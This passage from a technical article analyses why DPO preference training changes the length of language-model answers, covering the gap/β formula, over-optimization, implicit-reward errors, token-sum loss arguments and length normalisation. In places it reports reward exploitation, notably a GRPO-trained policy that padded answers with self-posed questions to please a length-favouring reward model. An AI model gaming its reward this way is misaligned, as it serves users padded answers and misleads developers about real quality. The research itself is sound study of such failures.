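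These estimates treat all prompts alike, although some questions get longer answers than others. This weakens the exponential prediction, because lengths can look exponential across a whole dataset without being exponential for any single prompt. It doesn't affect gap/β, because the gap compares answers to the same prompt.

### Where the formula fails

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the length change in Park and colleagues' experiments, the effect of β, and the rough size of the change. For both datasets, answers about twice as long as those in the data fall within the predicted range. The comparison can't be more exact because the doubling summarises runs with different values of β.

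The formula is less accurate about the course of training. It describes the optimum, so training that stops early should produce a smaller increase in length. But on the Anthropic conversations at β = 0.1, length had almost doubled after a tenth of a pass through the data, while the formula predicts a final increase of only 50% if lengths are normally distributed. If they are exponentially distributed, the formula allows a doubling, but the answers kept getting longer after that. Stopping early cannot explain an overshoot, so something the calculation leaves out must also raise the length.

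The assumption that reward keeps rising at the same rate may fail for very long answers. Few pairs contain such answers, so the labels provide little information about how to score them, and the policy's reward for them may rise faster than γ per token. Another possible cause is that most pairs have a single label, so DPO can keep widening the reward gap even after it has learned the average preference for length.

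The formula also fails when developers deliberately pair answers of similar length, because the gap then understates the reward for length. If ρ is the correlation between the lengths of two answers to the same prompt, the gap is γs²(1 − ρ), but the optimal policy still adds γs²/β tokens. At a correlation of 0.5, the increase is twice gap/β. If the lengths match exactly, the gap is zero whatever the reward for length, so the pairs provide no direct evidence about how long answers should be.

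*Diverse, not Short* (2025) used DPO with β at 0.1 to make a model's answers more varied. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair had comparable lengths, so the formula predicts little change in length, but the model's answers became longer. The paper suggests that the data contained too many pairs in which both answers were long. That explanation is untested but plausible, because training on long pairs can change how the model answers in general, even when the two answers in each pair are similar in length.

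DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO training that started from a supervised fine-tuned model reduced average length on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, from 1,254 to 921 tokens, while the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, length fell from 580 to 533 tokens. These results are compatible with the covariance version of the formula, because length and reward can be negatively correlated among a model's own answers, particularly if many of its long answers ramble. This can happen even when the preferred answers are longer on average in a dataset written by other models.

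Shapira and colleagues give another reason the sign can change. As β shrinks, exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the answers with the highest rewards. If those answers are short, a small β can shorten answers even when longer ones earn more reward on average.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels by comparing two models trained on preference pairs from the same collection of answers. For one, the larger language model's answer always counted as the better one. For the other, GPT-4o judged which answers were better. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval's prompts, so changing how the answers were judged was enough to change the length. The paper gives GPT-4o's preference for longer answers only as a likely explanation.

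The gaps are also larger in some newer datasets. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs that GPT models judged for *Olmo 3*, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Even if the average gap were only 50 tokens, the formula would predict 500 extra tokens at β = 0.1. Length control during DPO made Olmo 3's answers substantially shorter but reduced its performance somewhat.

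### What β controls in practice

In the formula, halving β doubles the number of added tokens. In a real run, the amount of training matters as well.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured both effects on the Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using DPO and two related methods. Smaller values of β led to a larger KL divergence after one pass over the training data. As the divergence grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. At the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did from theirs, so β alone does not determine how far a model moves.

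With small values of β, most runs reached their best win rate after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss would not solve this, because Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the loss and the win rate. Stopping a run early and raising β both limit how far the policy moves, but neither removes the reward for extra length.

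The form of DPO's loss may also make β a weaker restraint than it appears to be. With one-sided labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, whereas the related method IPO uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap. In these experiments, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization. This supports the argument, although β does not mean quite the same thing in the two losses.

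Repeating DPO can further weaken the effect of β. Some developers let the trained policy write new answers, rank them and train on the rankings. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference model and the reward stays the same, the exponential factors multiply. Two rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05. Under the exponential model of the Anthropic conversations, the average length would double in the first round and have no finite value in the second.

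Ranking answers by the implicit reward can widen the length gap. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the answers chosen by a DPO model's implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Another round of DPO on those pairs would train the model on a much larger length gap than most human-labelled data contain.

### When the shorter answer is chosen

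Reversing the gap, so that chosen answers are shorter than rejected ones, should shorten a model's answers. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2026), Hong, Liu and colleagues tested this on a reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before giving a final answer. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and had it write 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems. They kept the 988 problems on which all 16 solutions were correct, then labelled the shortest solution to each as chosen and the longest as rejected.

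Both answers in each pair were correct, so the pairs consistently rewarded brevity without rewarding wrong answers. Training lasted only 50 steps on about 400 pairs, with β set to 0.1. The table gives accuracy and average length on MATH-500, a set of 500 fairly hard problems, and GSM8K, a set of school problems.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
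| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

Standard DPO shortened the solutions by 33% on MATH-500 and 37% on GSM8K, with almost no loss of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected answers to learn from, shortened them by only 9% on MATH-500. On GSM8K it shortened them more than DPO did, but accuracy fell by over 2 percentage points. LCPO, the method Hong and colleagues propose, drops the reference model and compares the two answers by their average probability per token. It shortened solutions by 54% on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

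This reversal is strong evidence that DPO doesn't always produce longer text. But it confirms only the direction the formula predicts, because the assumptions behind gap/β no longer hold. The shortest of 16 solutions is always the preferred one here, so a larger penalty per token always fits the labels better, and the optimum would be to write as little as possible. Dividing a gap of a thousand tokens by a β of 0.1 would give a reduction of 10,000 tokens, more than twice the original average on MATH-500. The short training run, rather than β, probably determined the size of the reduction.

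Hong and colleagues also used LCPO to train on harder problems, where even the shortest solutions were longer. When the chosen solutions averaged 2,232 tokens, the trained model wrote 2,033 tokens on MATH-500, and when they averaged 3,681, it wrote 3,130. The researchers conclude that output length rises with the length of the chosen answers, but training on all the problems together, with chosen solutions averaging 3,270 tokens, gave longer output than training on the medium-difficulty problems, where the chosen solutions averaged 3,637. The length gap between chosen and rejected answers and the difficulty of the problems also varied between these datasets, so the length of the chosen answers was not the only possible cause.

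Training for shorter answers can reduce accuracy. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on pairs in which the chosen answer was the shortest correct solution and the rejected one was either much longer or both longer and wrong. Standard DPO cut the average length of correct solutions on MATH-500 from 3,709 to 2,777 tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.4%. The average across all solutions, including incorrect ones, fell only 12%, from 4,621 to 4,074 tokens. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.3%.

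Pan and colleagues say accuracy fell because both answers became less likely during training, as often happens in ordinary DPO. When they added a loss term that also trains the model on the chosen solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 92.8% and correct solutions became even shorter, at 2,373 tokens.

The preference pairs rewarded a low token count, and after standard DPO the model used fewer tokens without removing the redundant steps. Its correct solutions averaged 124 steps, up from 111, because it split its work into more, shorter steps.

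## How the implicit reward scores answers unlike its training data

On the Anthropic conversations, answers grew longer than the gap/β calculation could account for, perhaps because the implicit reward overvalues answers longer than those in the preference data.

### Length and reward inside and outside the data

Park and colleagues tested this on models trained with β at 0.1, some of them with a length penalty in the loss. They used each model's implicit reward to score the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data, then new answers the model had written. For each set, they fitted a straight line to reward against length. In the preference data, the correlation was weak or absent, and a strong penalty made it negative. On the models' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward.

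Park and colleagues base their explanation on an idea from RLHF. There, a separate reward model has to score whatever the policy writes during training, including text unlike anything in the preference data, and nothing corrects its errors on such text. They argue that DPO has the same problem, even though it generates no text during training, because the trained policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. On their account, this reward hardly depends on length in familiar answers but rises with length in unfamiliar ones, and the policy exploits the error.

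An invented reward shows how this could happen. Suppose that length has no effect on the reward up to 100 tokens, but each token beyond that adds 0.01. If every answer in the data has at most 100 tokens, a regression on the data finds no length bias. But a 200-token answer gets an extra reward of 1. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its probability relative to the shorter answers by about 22,000, compared with the reference model. More generally, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward's reliance on a feature such as length by the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit, which depends on both the reward and the answers used for the fit.

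The contrast does not establish that errors outside the data caused the longer answers. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even one trained on random labels, so this optimality is not evidence about the cause. The policy's answers also probably vary more in length than those in the data, and a wider spread raises the share of variance that length explains even if the slope stays the same. If the spread of lengths doubled and nothing else changed, a share of 5% would become 17%.

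### How much of the correlation is built in

Part of the correlation may come from how the reward is calculated. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own answers each token adds zero or more on average, so longer answers tend to score higher even if training has not changed how long the policy's answers are. Park and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, which is inferred from the definition of the reward rather than from experiments.

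Let π(L) and π_ref(L) be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model write an answer of exactly L tokens. The average implicit reward of the policy's own L-token answers is then

average reward at length L = β · log(π(L) / π_ref(L)) + β · KL_L

where KL_L is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model among answers of that length. The term with the logarithm is the reward for length itself, which rises with L only if the policy has shifted towards longer answers. KL_L reflects changes in wording and content. It is never negative, and it usually grows with L because a longer answer contains more places where the two models can differ.

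Suppose the policy and the reference model write answers with the same distribution of lengths, averaging 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. At every tenth token, the reference model gives two options equal probability, while the policy gives one of them a higher probability. The two models assign the same probabilities at all other positions.

| The policy's choice | KL divergence per 100 tokens | Variance in reward explained by length |
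|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 80–20 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 90–10 | 3.7 | 44% |

This policy has no length bias, yet length explains up to 44% of the variance in its reward, near the top of the range that Park and colleagues found. The same arithmetic is consistent with a weak correlation between length and reward in the preference data, because the average score per token can be close to zero when neither model wrote the answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives a related reason to average the log ratio over tokens instead of summing it. With a sum, the difference in reward between two answers grows with the number of tokens.

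Sampling many answers from both models for the same prompts and comparing how often each length occurs would settle how much of the slope is a reward for length. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's frequency to the reference model's, and the rest of the slope is built in. Scoring the reference model's answers too is a check that takes less computation. In the 90–10 example with β at 0.1, each extra 100 tokens raises the average reward by 0.37 on the policy's answers and lowers it by 0.51 on the reference model's. A reward for length would raise the average on both. Park and colleagues' models did write longer answers than their starting model, so some of the slope must come from a reward for length, but the regression cannot show how much.

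### Evidence from other methods and model sizes

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) ran an experiment that works as a partial control. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four methods and scored each policy's own answers with the same log ratio. They measured length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not produce the correlation.

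DPO and SimPO both showed the upward slope, although SimPO, which trains on the average log-probability per token, produced shorter answers overall. The slope was much weaker for REBEL and for Matrenok and colleagues' own method, QRPO, which both train on a reward model's numerical scores instead of on chosen and rejected labels. The reward model they used was built to resist length bias, and they conjecture that converting its scores into labels removed that resistance.

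The comparison weakens the explanation that summing over tokens causes the correlation, because not all four policies showed a strong one. It does not rule that explanation out, because the policies may have moved different distances from the reference model, and the correlation that summing produces depends on that distance. QRPO also trains the log ratio of a whole answer towards a target that does not depend on length, which works against accumulation over tokens.

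In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log ratio of each policy's own summaries on length, for every model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variance when the policy had a small KL divergence from the reference model. Accumulation alone doesn't easily explain this, because the correlation it builds in should grow with the divergence, as it does in the table above. A policy that has changed little except the length of its summaries would fit the result, because its log ratio would depend on almost nothing else. That explanation also fits the early jump in length on the Anthropic conversations.

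Length also explained much more of the variance in the model with 1 billion parameters than in those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when its capacity is limited, either by its size or by having to stay close to its reference model. That is plausible, but the smallest model also moved furthest from its reference model at the same β, which would strengthen the built-in correlation. The exact percentages may also be misleading because the regression equation has no constant term. If the variance was measured from zero instead of from the average, even a reward that was identical for every answer would seem to depend on length. With the lengths in the example above, length would appear to explain 80% of that reward's variance.

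Testing the implicit reward on answers from other sources avoids accumulation on the policy's own text. Ferrara and colleagues compared how well it predicted labels on held-out MultiPref pairs whose answers differed greatly in length and on the remaining pairs. After standard DPO, it did better on the pairs with large length differences, by 0.13 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.09 for one with 8 billion. Part of this gap may arise because the content of those pairs makes them easier to predict. Still, the gap suggests that the implicit reward can rely on length within familiar data, where Park and colleagues found little sign of it, and that it does so somewhat less in the larger model.

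### Over-optimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC

These policies also deteriorate in ways other than length. In the over-optimization study, win rates rose and then fell with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the loss max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the early peaks may have come somewhat before or after the quarter mark.

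DPO's endless push to widen the gap cannot fully explain why training goes too far, because SLiC over-optimized about as much without such a push. SLiC's loss reaches zero once the gap for a pair reaches 1, and the pair then stops affecting the policy.

The hump is well supported. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the Anthropic conversations. Its exact shape is less certain. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as theirs. Training with a length penalty did not prevent over-optimization, so length alone does not explain the decline.

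For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. A possible explanation is that the reward is accurate on answers like those in the dataset but scores the policy's own answers inaccurately.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

If a policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, cutting these to 0.02 and 0.01 leaves the DPO loss for that pair unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between their log ratios. The 0.27 taken from the two answers has to go to other answers, and the pair's loss does not depend on which ones.

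Rafailov and colleagues write the preference data as a matrix in which each pair is a row, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 for every other possible answer. Their dataset had 92,000 pairs, but the number of possible answers is far larger, so a policy can change in many ways without changing the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in any pair. They prove that infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data, under conditions that can hold when labels contradict each other.

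A simple example has one prompt and three answers. In one training pair y₁ is preferred to y₂, in another y₂ is preferred to y₁, and y₃ appears in no pair. If the reference model makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimizes the loss. This includes a policy that chooses each of them half the time and one that almost always writes y₃.

The example proves that such solutions exist, but training would not necessarily reach them. At the reference model, the gradients from the two pairs are equal and opposite, so an update that includes both would leave the policy unchanged. An explicit reward model has no data on y₃ either, but in RLHF the KL penalty applies to the policy's own answers. It would therefore penalize a policy that almost always wrote y₃, while DPO's loss does not include this penalty.

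Rafailov and colleagues studied what training does in practice using an artificial task in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time. They fine-tuned the network on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, at each of three values of β. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions.

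Every sequence in this task has the same number of steps, so the experiment provides no evidence about length. The general argument does not imply a shift towards long answers either, because the freed probability could go to very short ones. Whether it goes to longer or shorter answers must depend on how the network generalises from its training pairs. If longer answers won more often in those pairs, the network could easily extend that pattern to still longer answers, but the loss neither requires nor prevents this.

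An appendix to the same paper describes a mechanism that might favour length. In the token-by-token derivation of DPO, the value of the text so far includes the value of everything that could follow, even continuations that are absent from the data. Suppose that a familiar continuation is worth 0, but the model wrongly gives an unfamiliar one a value of 1, and the reference model chooses the unfamiliar one 1% of the time. The combined value is

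V = β · log(0.99 + 0.01 · e^(1/β))

which is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05. With a small β, a rare error can therefore dominate the value.

The end token has no continuation whose value could be overestimated, so overestimates of this kind make continuing more attractive than stopping. This would favour longer answers, although Rafailov and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. This explanation is also an interpretation, because DPO never computes these values as targets during training.

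### Labelling new pairs with the implicit reward

When developers use a DPO model's implicit reward to label its own answers, longer answers tend to score higher, whether the reward's correlation with length is genuine or built in. The next round of DPO then trains on those labels.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* tested this with Zephyr-7B-beta, a model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, labelled the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again. This labelling produced the length gap of about a thousand characters mentioned earlier. In UltraFeedback itself, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred answers average 198 words and rejected ones 175, a gap of perhaps 140 characters.

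The researchers then subtracted a fixed amount per character from the implicit reward before choosing the labels. A penalty of 0.023 brought the average length gap close to zero. They measured the effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Penalty per character | Average length of answers | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
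| None | 2,570 characters | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 characters | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 characters | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Before this round, the model had a win rate of 10.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. Training on the unpenalised labels raised the ordinary win rate by almost 5 points but the length-controlled rate by less than 1, so most of the apparent improvement came with the extra length. The moderate penalty raised both by more than 6 points. Doubling the penalty made the answers much shorter and removed most of the improvement, which suggests that the longer answers also contained useful material.

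On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. The implicit reward usually does worse than this on unfamiliar answers. However, GPT-4o often favours longer answers too, so part of the agreement may reflect a shared bias. The researchers mixed the new pairs with some of the original ones to limit the influence of faulty labels, but still saw no further improvement after three rounds.

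### Small biases and fresh answers

A separate reward model can also pass on a bias, and the bias may come from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed the examples that contained a particular format, such as lists or bold text. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for that format, always labeling the formatted version as preferred. After training on the cleaned data alone, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

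A hundred pairs would probably affect length less. Zhang and colleagues had removed every example that could have counteracted the new format pairs, whereas almost every ordinary preference pair contains some information about length. But the experiment shows that the reward can have a strong bias even when that bias would barely be visible in a dataset's averages.

DPO then amplified the bias. Zhang and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on those pairs. The policy used more lists and bold text than before, even when the reward model had been trained on the cleaned data. They also tested an iterative version of DPO with the same total number of labels, in which the policy generated new answers after each third of the prompts. After the first 20,000 pairs, this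 version was about as biased as ordinary DPO after 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias further. PPO, which also trains on fresh answers, also ended up more biased than ordinary DPO.

On pairs of answers that differed only in format, the implicit reward of Zephyr-7B-beta preferred bold text in 37.5% of cases and lists in 50%, so it showed no bias towards either. But other models had written these answers, and a reward that looks unbiased on them may still favour a feature in the policy's own answers.

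Newly generated answers can also expose biases that a fixed dataset would never reveal. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using a reward model that favoured long answers. The developers switched from DPO to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several new answers to each prompt. When the reward model's score was the only signal, the policy learned to add its own questions and answer them. Few human-written preference pairs would contain this behaviour, so their labels could not have discouraged it. Adding a length penalty and a KL penalty brought the average answer on one test down to 1,220 tokens, compared with 2,064 after DPO.

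Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the largest policies that Park, Rafailov, Matrenok, Ferrara and their colleagues tested had about 8 billion parameters. The weaker reliance on length in larger models is therefore a trend among models that are small by current standards, and it may not continue at the size of the models most people use.

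## Whether DPO's sum over tokens itself favours length

The DPO loss itself is a possible cause of long answers, along with the labels and the way the implicit reward scores unfamiliar text. The implicit reward has one term for every token, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO depend on length in addition to any bias in the data. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach the same conclusion by a different proof. If they are right, DPO could favour long answers even when the labels don't, and balancing the preference data would not be enough to prevent this. Raheja and Pochhi, by contrast, attribute the problem to a biased reward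 combined with too little regularisation.

### The argument from the number of terms

Lu and colleagues write the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair, Δ, as a difference between two sums:

Δ = β · Σ_{t=1…T_w} log(π/π_ref) − β · Σ_{t=1…T_l} log(π/π_ref)

The first sum runs over the T_w tokens of the chosen answer and the second over the T_l tokens of the rejected one. The argument is that if the chosen answer is much longer, its extra terms inflate Δ, so its reward is overestimated and contributes more to the update. If the chosen answer is shorter, DPO would underestimate its reward and learn less from the pair. The model would then learn from long answers that merely look plausible and neglect sound short ones.

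The sum over tokens cannot favour length at the start of training, because every log ratio is then zero and every pair has the same weight, σ(−Δ) = 0.5. Later, the extra terms from a longer answer can raise or lower Δ, depending on their sign. The table assumes β = 0.1, one answer of 200 tokens and one of 100, and the same average log ratio per token for both.

| Log ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Δ if the chosen answer is longer | Weight | Δ if the chosen answer is shorter | Weight |
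|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, +0.05 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +0.10, −0.10 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| −0.05, −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the longer chosen answer gets a larger margin, as Lu and colleagues say, but a larger margin lowers the pair's weight. In the last row, both answers become less likely, as often happens in DPO, and the effect of length reverses. The pair with the longer chosen answer keeps its full weight, while the pair with the shorter one has lost most of its weight. DPO may therefore give too little weight to pairs with short chosen answers because their margins grow too quickly, rather than because it underestimates the reward of those answers.

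The weight is only one part of the update. The other part, ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x), is also a sum over tokens, and longer answers add more terms to it throughout training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that long answers can dominate training for this reason. However, a long rejected answer is pushed down by as many terms as a long chosen answer is pushed up. If labellers prefer a long answer a to a short answer b with probability p, the average update from that pair at the start of training is proportional to

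(2p − 1) · (∇log π(a|x) − ∇log π(b|x))

At p = 0.5 the update is zero, however long a is. At any other p, more tokens usually make the update larger. The sum can therefore amplify a preference in the labels, but it cannot create one on the first step. It cannot create one at the exact optimum either, because a flexible policy trained on unlimited data fits the labels whatever the lengths. Any bias from the sum itself must arise between the first step and the optimum, as different pairs lose weight at different rates.

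### The argument from derivatives

Liu and colleagues treat the probabilities of the two answers as the variables of the loss and compare its derivatives:

|∂loss/∂π(y_w|x)| / |∂loss/∂π(y_l|x)| = π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x)

DPO's loss is more sensitive to the probability of whichever answer is less likely, which is usually the longer one because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. On this analysis, DPO mainly makes the chosen answer more likely when that answer is the longer of the two. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly makes it less likely, which does not guarantee that the model will prefer the shorter chosen one. Long answers therefore gain more from the first kind of pair than they lose from the second.

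The algebra is correct, but training changes the network's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. When the parameters change, an answer's probability changes by that probability times the change in its logarithm, and this extra factor cancels the ratio above. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are −βσ(−Δ) and +βσ(−Δ), which are equal in size at any length. If the ratio did not cancel, and the chosen answer had a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −100, the ratio would be e^100, or about 10^43, and the rejected answer would have practically no influence on training.

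Liu and colleagues also show that the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities in UltraFeedback closely follows their difference in length. But DPO subtracts from each one the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for long answers. At the start of training, this removes the dependence on length completely.

### Losses without a reference model

The argument is much stronger for losses that leave out the reference model. If the average token has a log-probability of −1, a 200-token answer totals −200 and a 100-token answer totals −100. With β at 0.1 and no reference model, Δ starts at −10 when the longer answer is the chosen one, which gives the pair a weight of 0.99995. When the shorter answer is chosen, Δ starts at +10 and the weight is 0.00005. The training signal would therefore come almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer won.

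Meng and colleagues tested such a loss by removing the length correction from their own method, SimPO, which has no reference model. In one test, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had fine-tuned on conversations. Without the correction, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 2,345 characters instead of 1,868, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The text also became repetitive. When they started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, removing the correction made answers slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2 but about a quarter longer on Arena-Hard.

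Meng and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token, in answers held out from training. It was 0.82 for SimPO without its length correction, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. They take this as a sign that DPO's reference model partly corrects for length. They caution that the correlation does not predict how much a model writes, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

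### Training on pairs sorted by length

To demonstrate the bias in DPO, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one and always shorter in the other. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each subset and on the full dataset, using both DPO and SamPO, their correction, which compares equal numbers of tokens. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks. The starting model averaged 49.69.

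| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

DPO lost 9 points when the chosen answers in its training data were always shorter than the rejected ones. Most of the loss came from IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, where the score fell to 6.00, compared with 43.76 after training on all pairs. Some IFEval tasks require more than 400 words, so a model that had learned to write very little would fail them. This may explain the low score, but Lu and colleagues do not report how long these models' answers were.

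In each subset, length predicts the label perfectly, so the experiment does not test DPO on unbiased labels. A model that learns to prefer short answers from the second subset is fitting its data. The collapse also doesn't always happen when chosen answers are shorter. Hong and colleagues' reasoning model kept its accuracy after DPO training on the shortest correct solutions, although the training run was very short.

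SamPO's result is more informative because SamPO used the same labels and avoided most of the collapse. The unequal sums must therefore have made the effect of those labels much worse. This fits the view that the sum amplifies a bias in the data. Testing whether the sum creates a bias would require a dataset in which the longer answer is preferred exactly half the time at every difference in length.

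Meng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. They trained their fine-tuned Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which they describe as strongly biased towards length, and DPO lengthened the model's answers by 62%, from 914 to 1,477 characters. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral model on pairs of its own answers, in which the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths, and DPO lengthened that model's answers by only 8%, from 1,676 to 1,808 characters. The loss was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels, the answers in the data or the starting model. The fine-tuned model also started with much shorter answers, which left more room for them to lengthen.

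Lu and colleagues found that standard DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed the length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, which averaged 421 tokens before training and 422 after. They suggest that the model's extensive earlier training had made its answer length stable. But when Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, also with β at 0.1, its answers grew from 326 to 393 tokens. The two groups used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data, and their measurements of the starting model's answer length differ by almost 100 tokens. Both experiments used the same sum over tokens, so the sum alone cannot determine whether answers grow.

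### Averaging over tokens

The most direct way to remove the dependence on the number of terms is to divide each sum by the length of the answer. Length-normalised DPO uses the loss

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Tülu 3's open training recipe uses this length-normalized version of DPO. β has to be much larger than in standard DPO because each log ratio is an average over tokens rather than a sum.

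Normalisation does not remove a length preference from the labels. If the policy is flexible enough to fit them exactly, the loss is lowest when

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(x, y) + c(x)) / β)

where r is the reward implied by the labels and c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with answers of 50 or 100 tokens, the optimal policy under standard DPO wrote the long answer 88% of the time at β = 0.1. With β multiplied by the average length of 75, to give 7.5, the normalised loss has an optimum of 83%.

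The normalised loss can even introduce a preference for length. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to four answers: one good and one bad at 100 tokens, and one good and one bad at 200. Good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, so the reward does not depend on length. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 leaves the share of long answers at 50%. The normalised loss with β = 15 (0.1 times the average length of 150 tokens) raises it to 61%, because the log-probability that a good answer gains is proportional to its length. These calculations describe the exact optimum, which real training may never reach, but they imply that any shortening from normalisation must come from the course of training rather than from the optimum.

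The experimental results are mixed. On the length-biased data, Meng and colleagues found that normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. On the data with comparable lengths, it lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. Lu and colleagues tried a similar version, multiplying the difference between the two averages by the pair's mean length to restore the original scale. With this version, Tülu 2's answers averaged 283 tokens, compared with 372 after standard DPO and 262 before training, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 14.5%.

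SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues argue that this score is closer to what matters when a model generates text, because no reference model takes part in generation. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen answer with a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20%.

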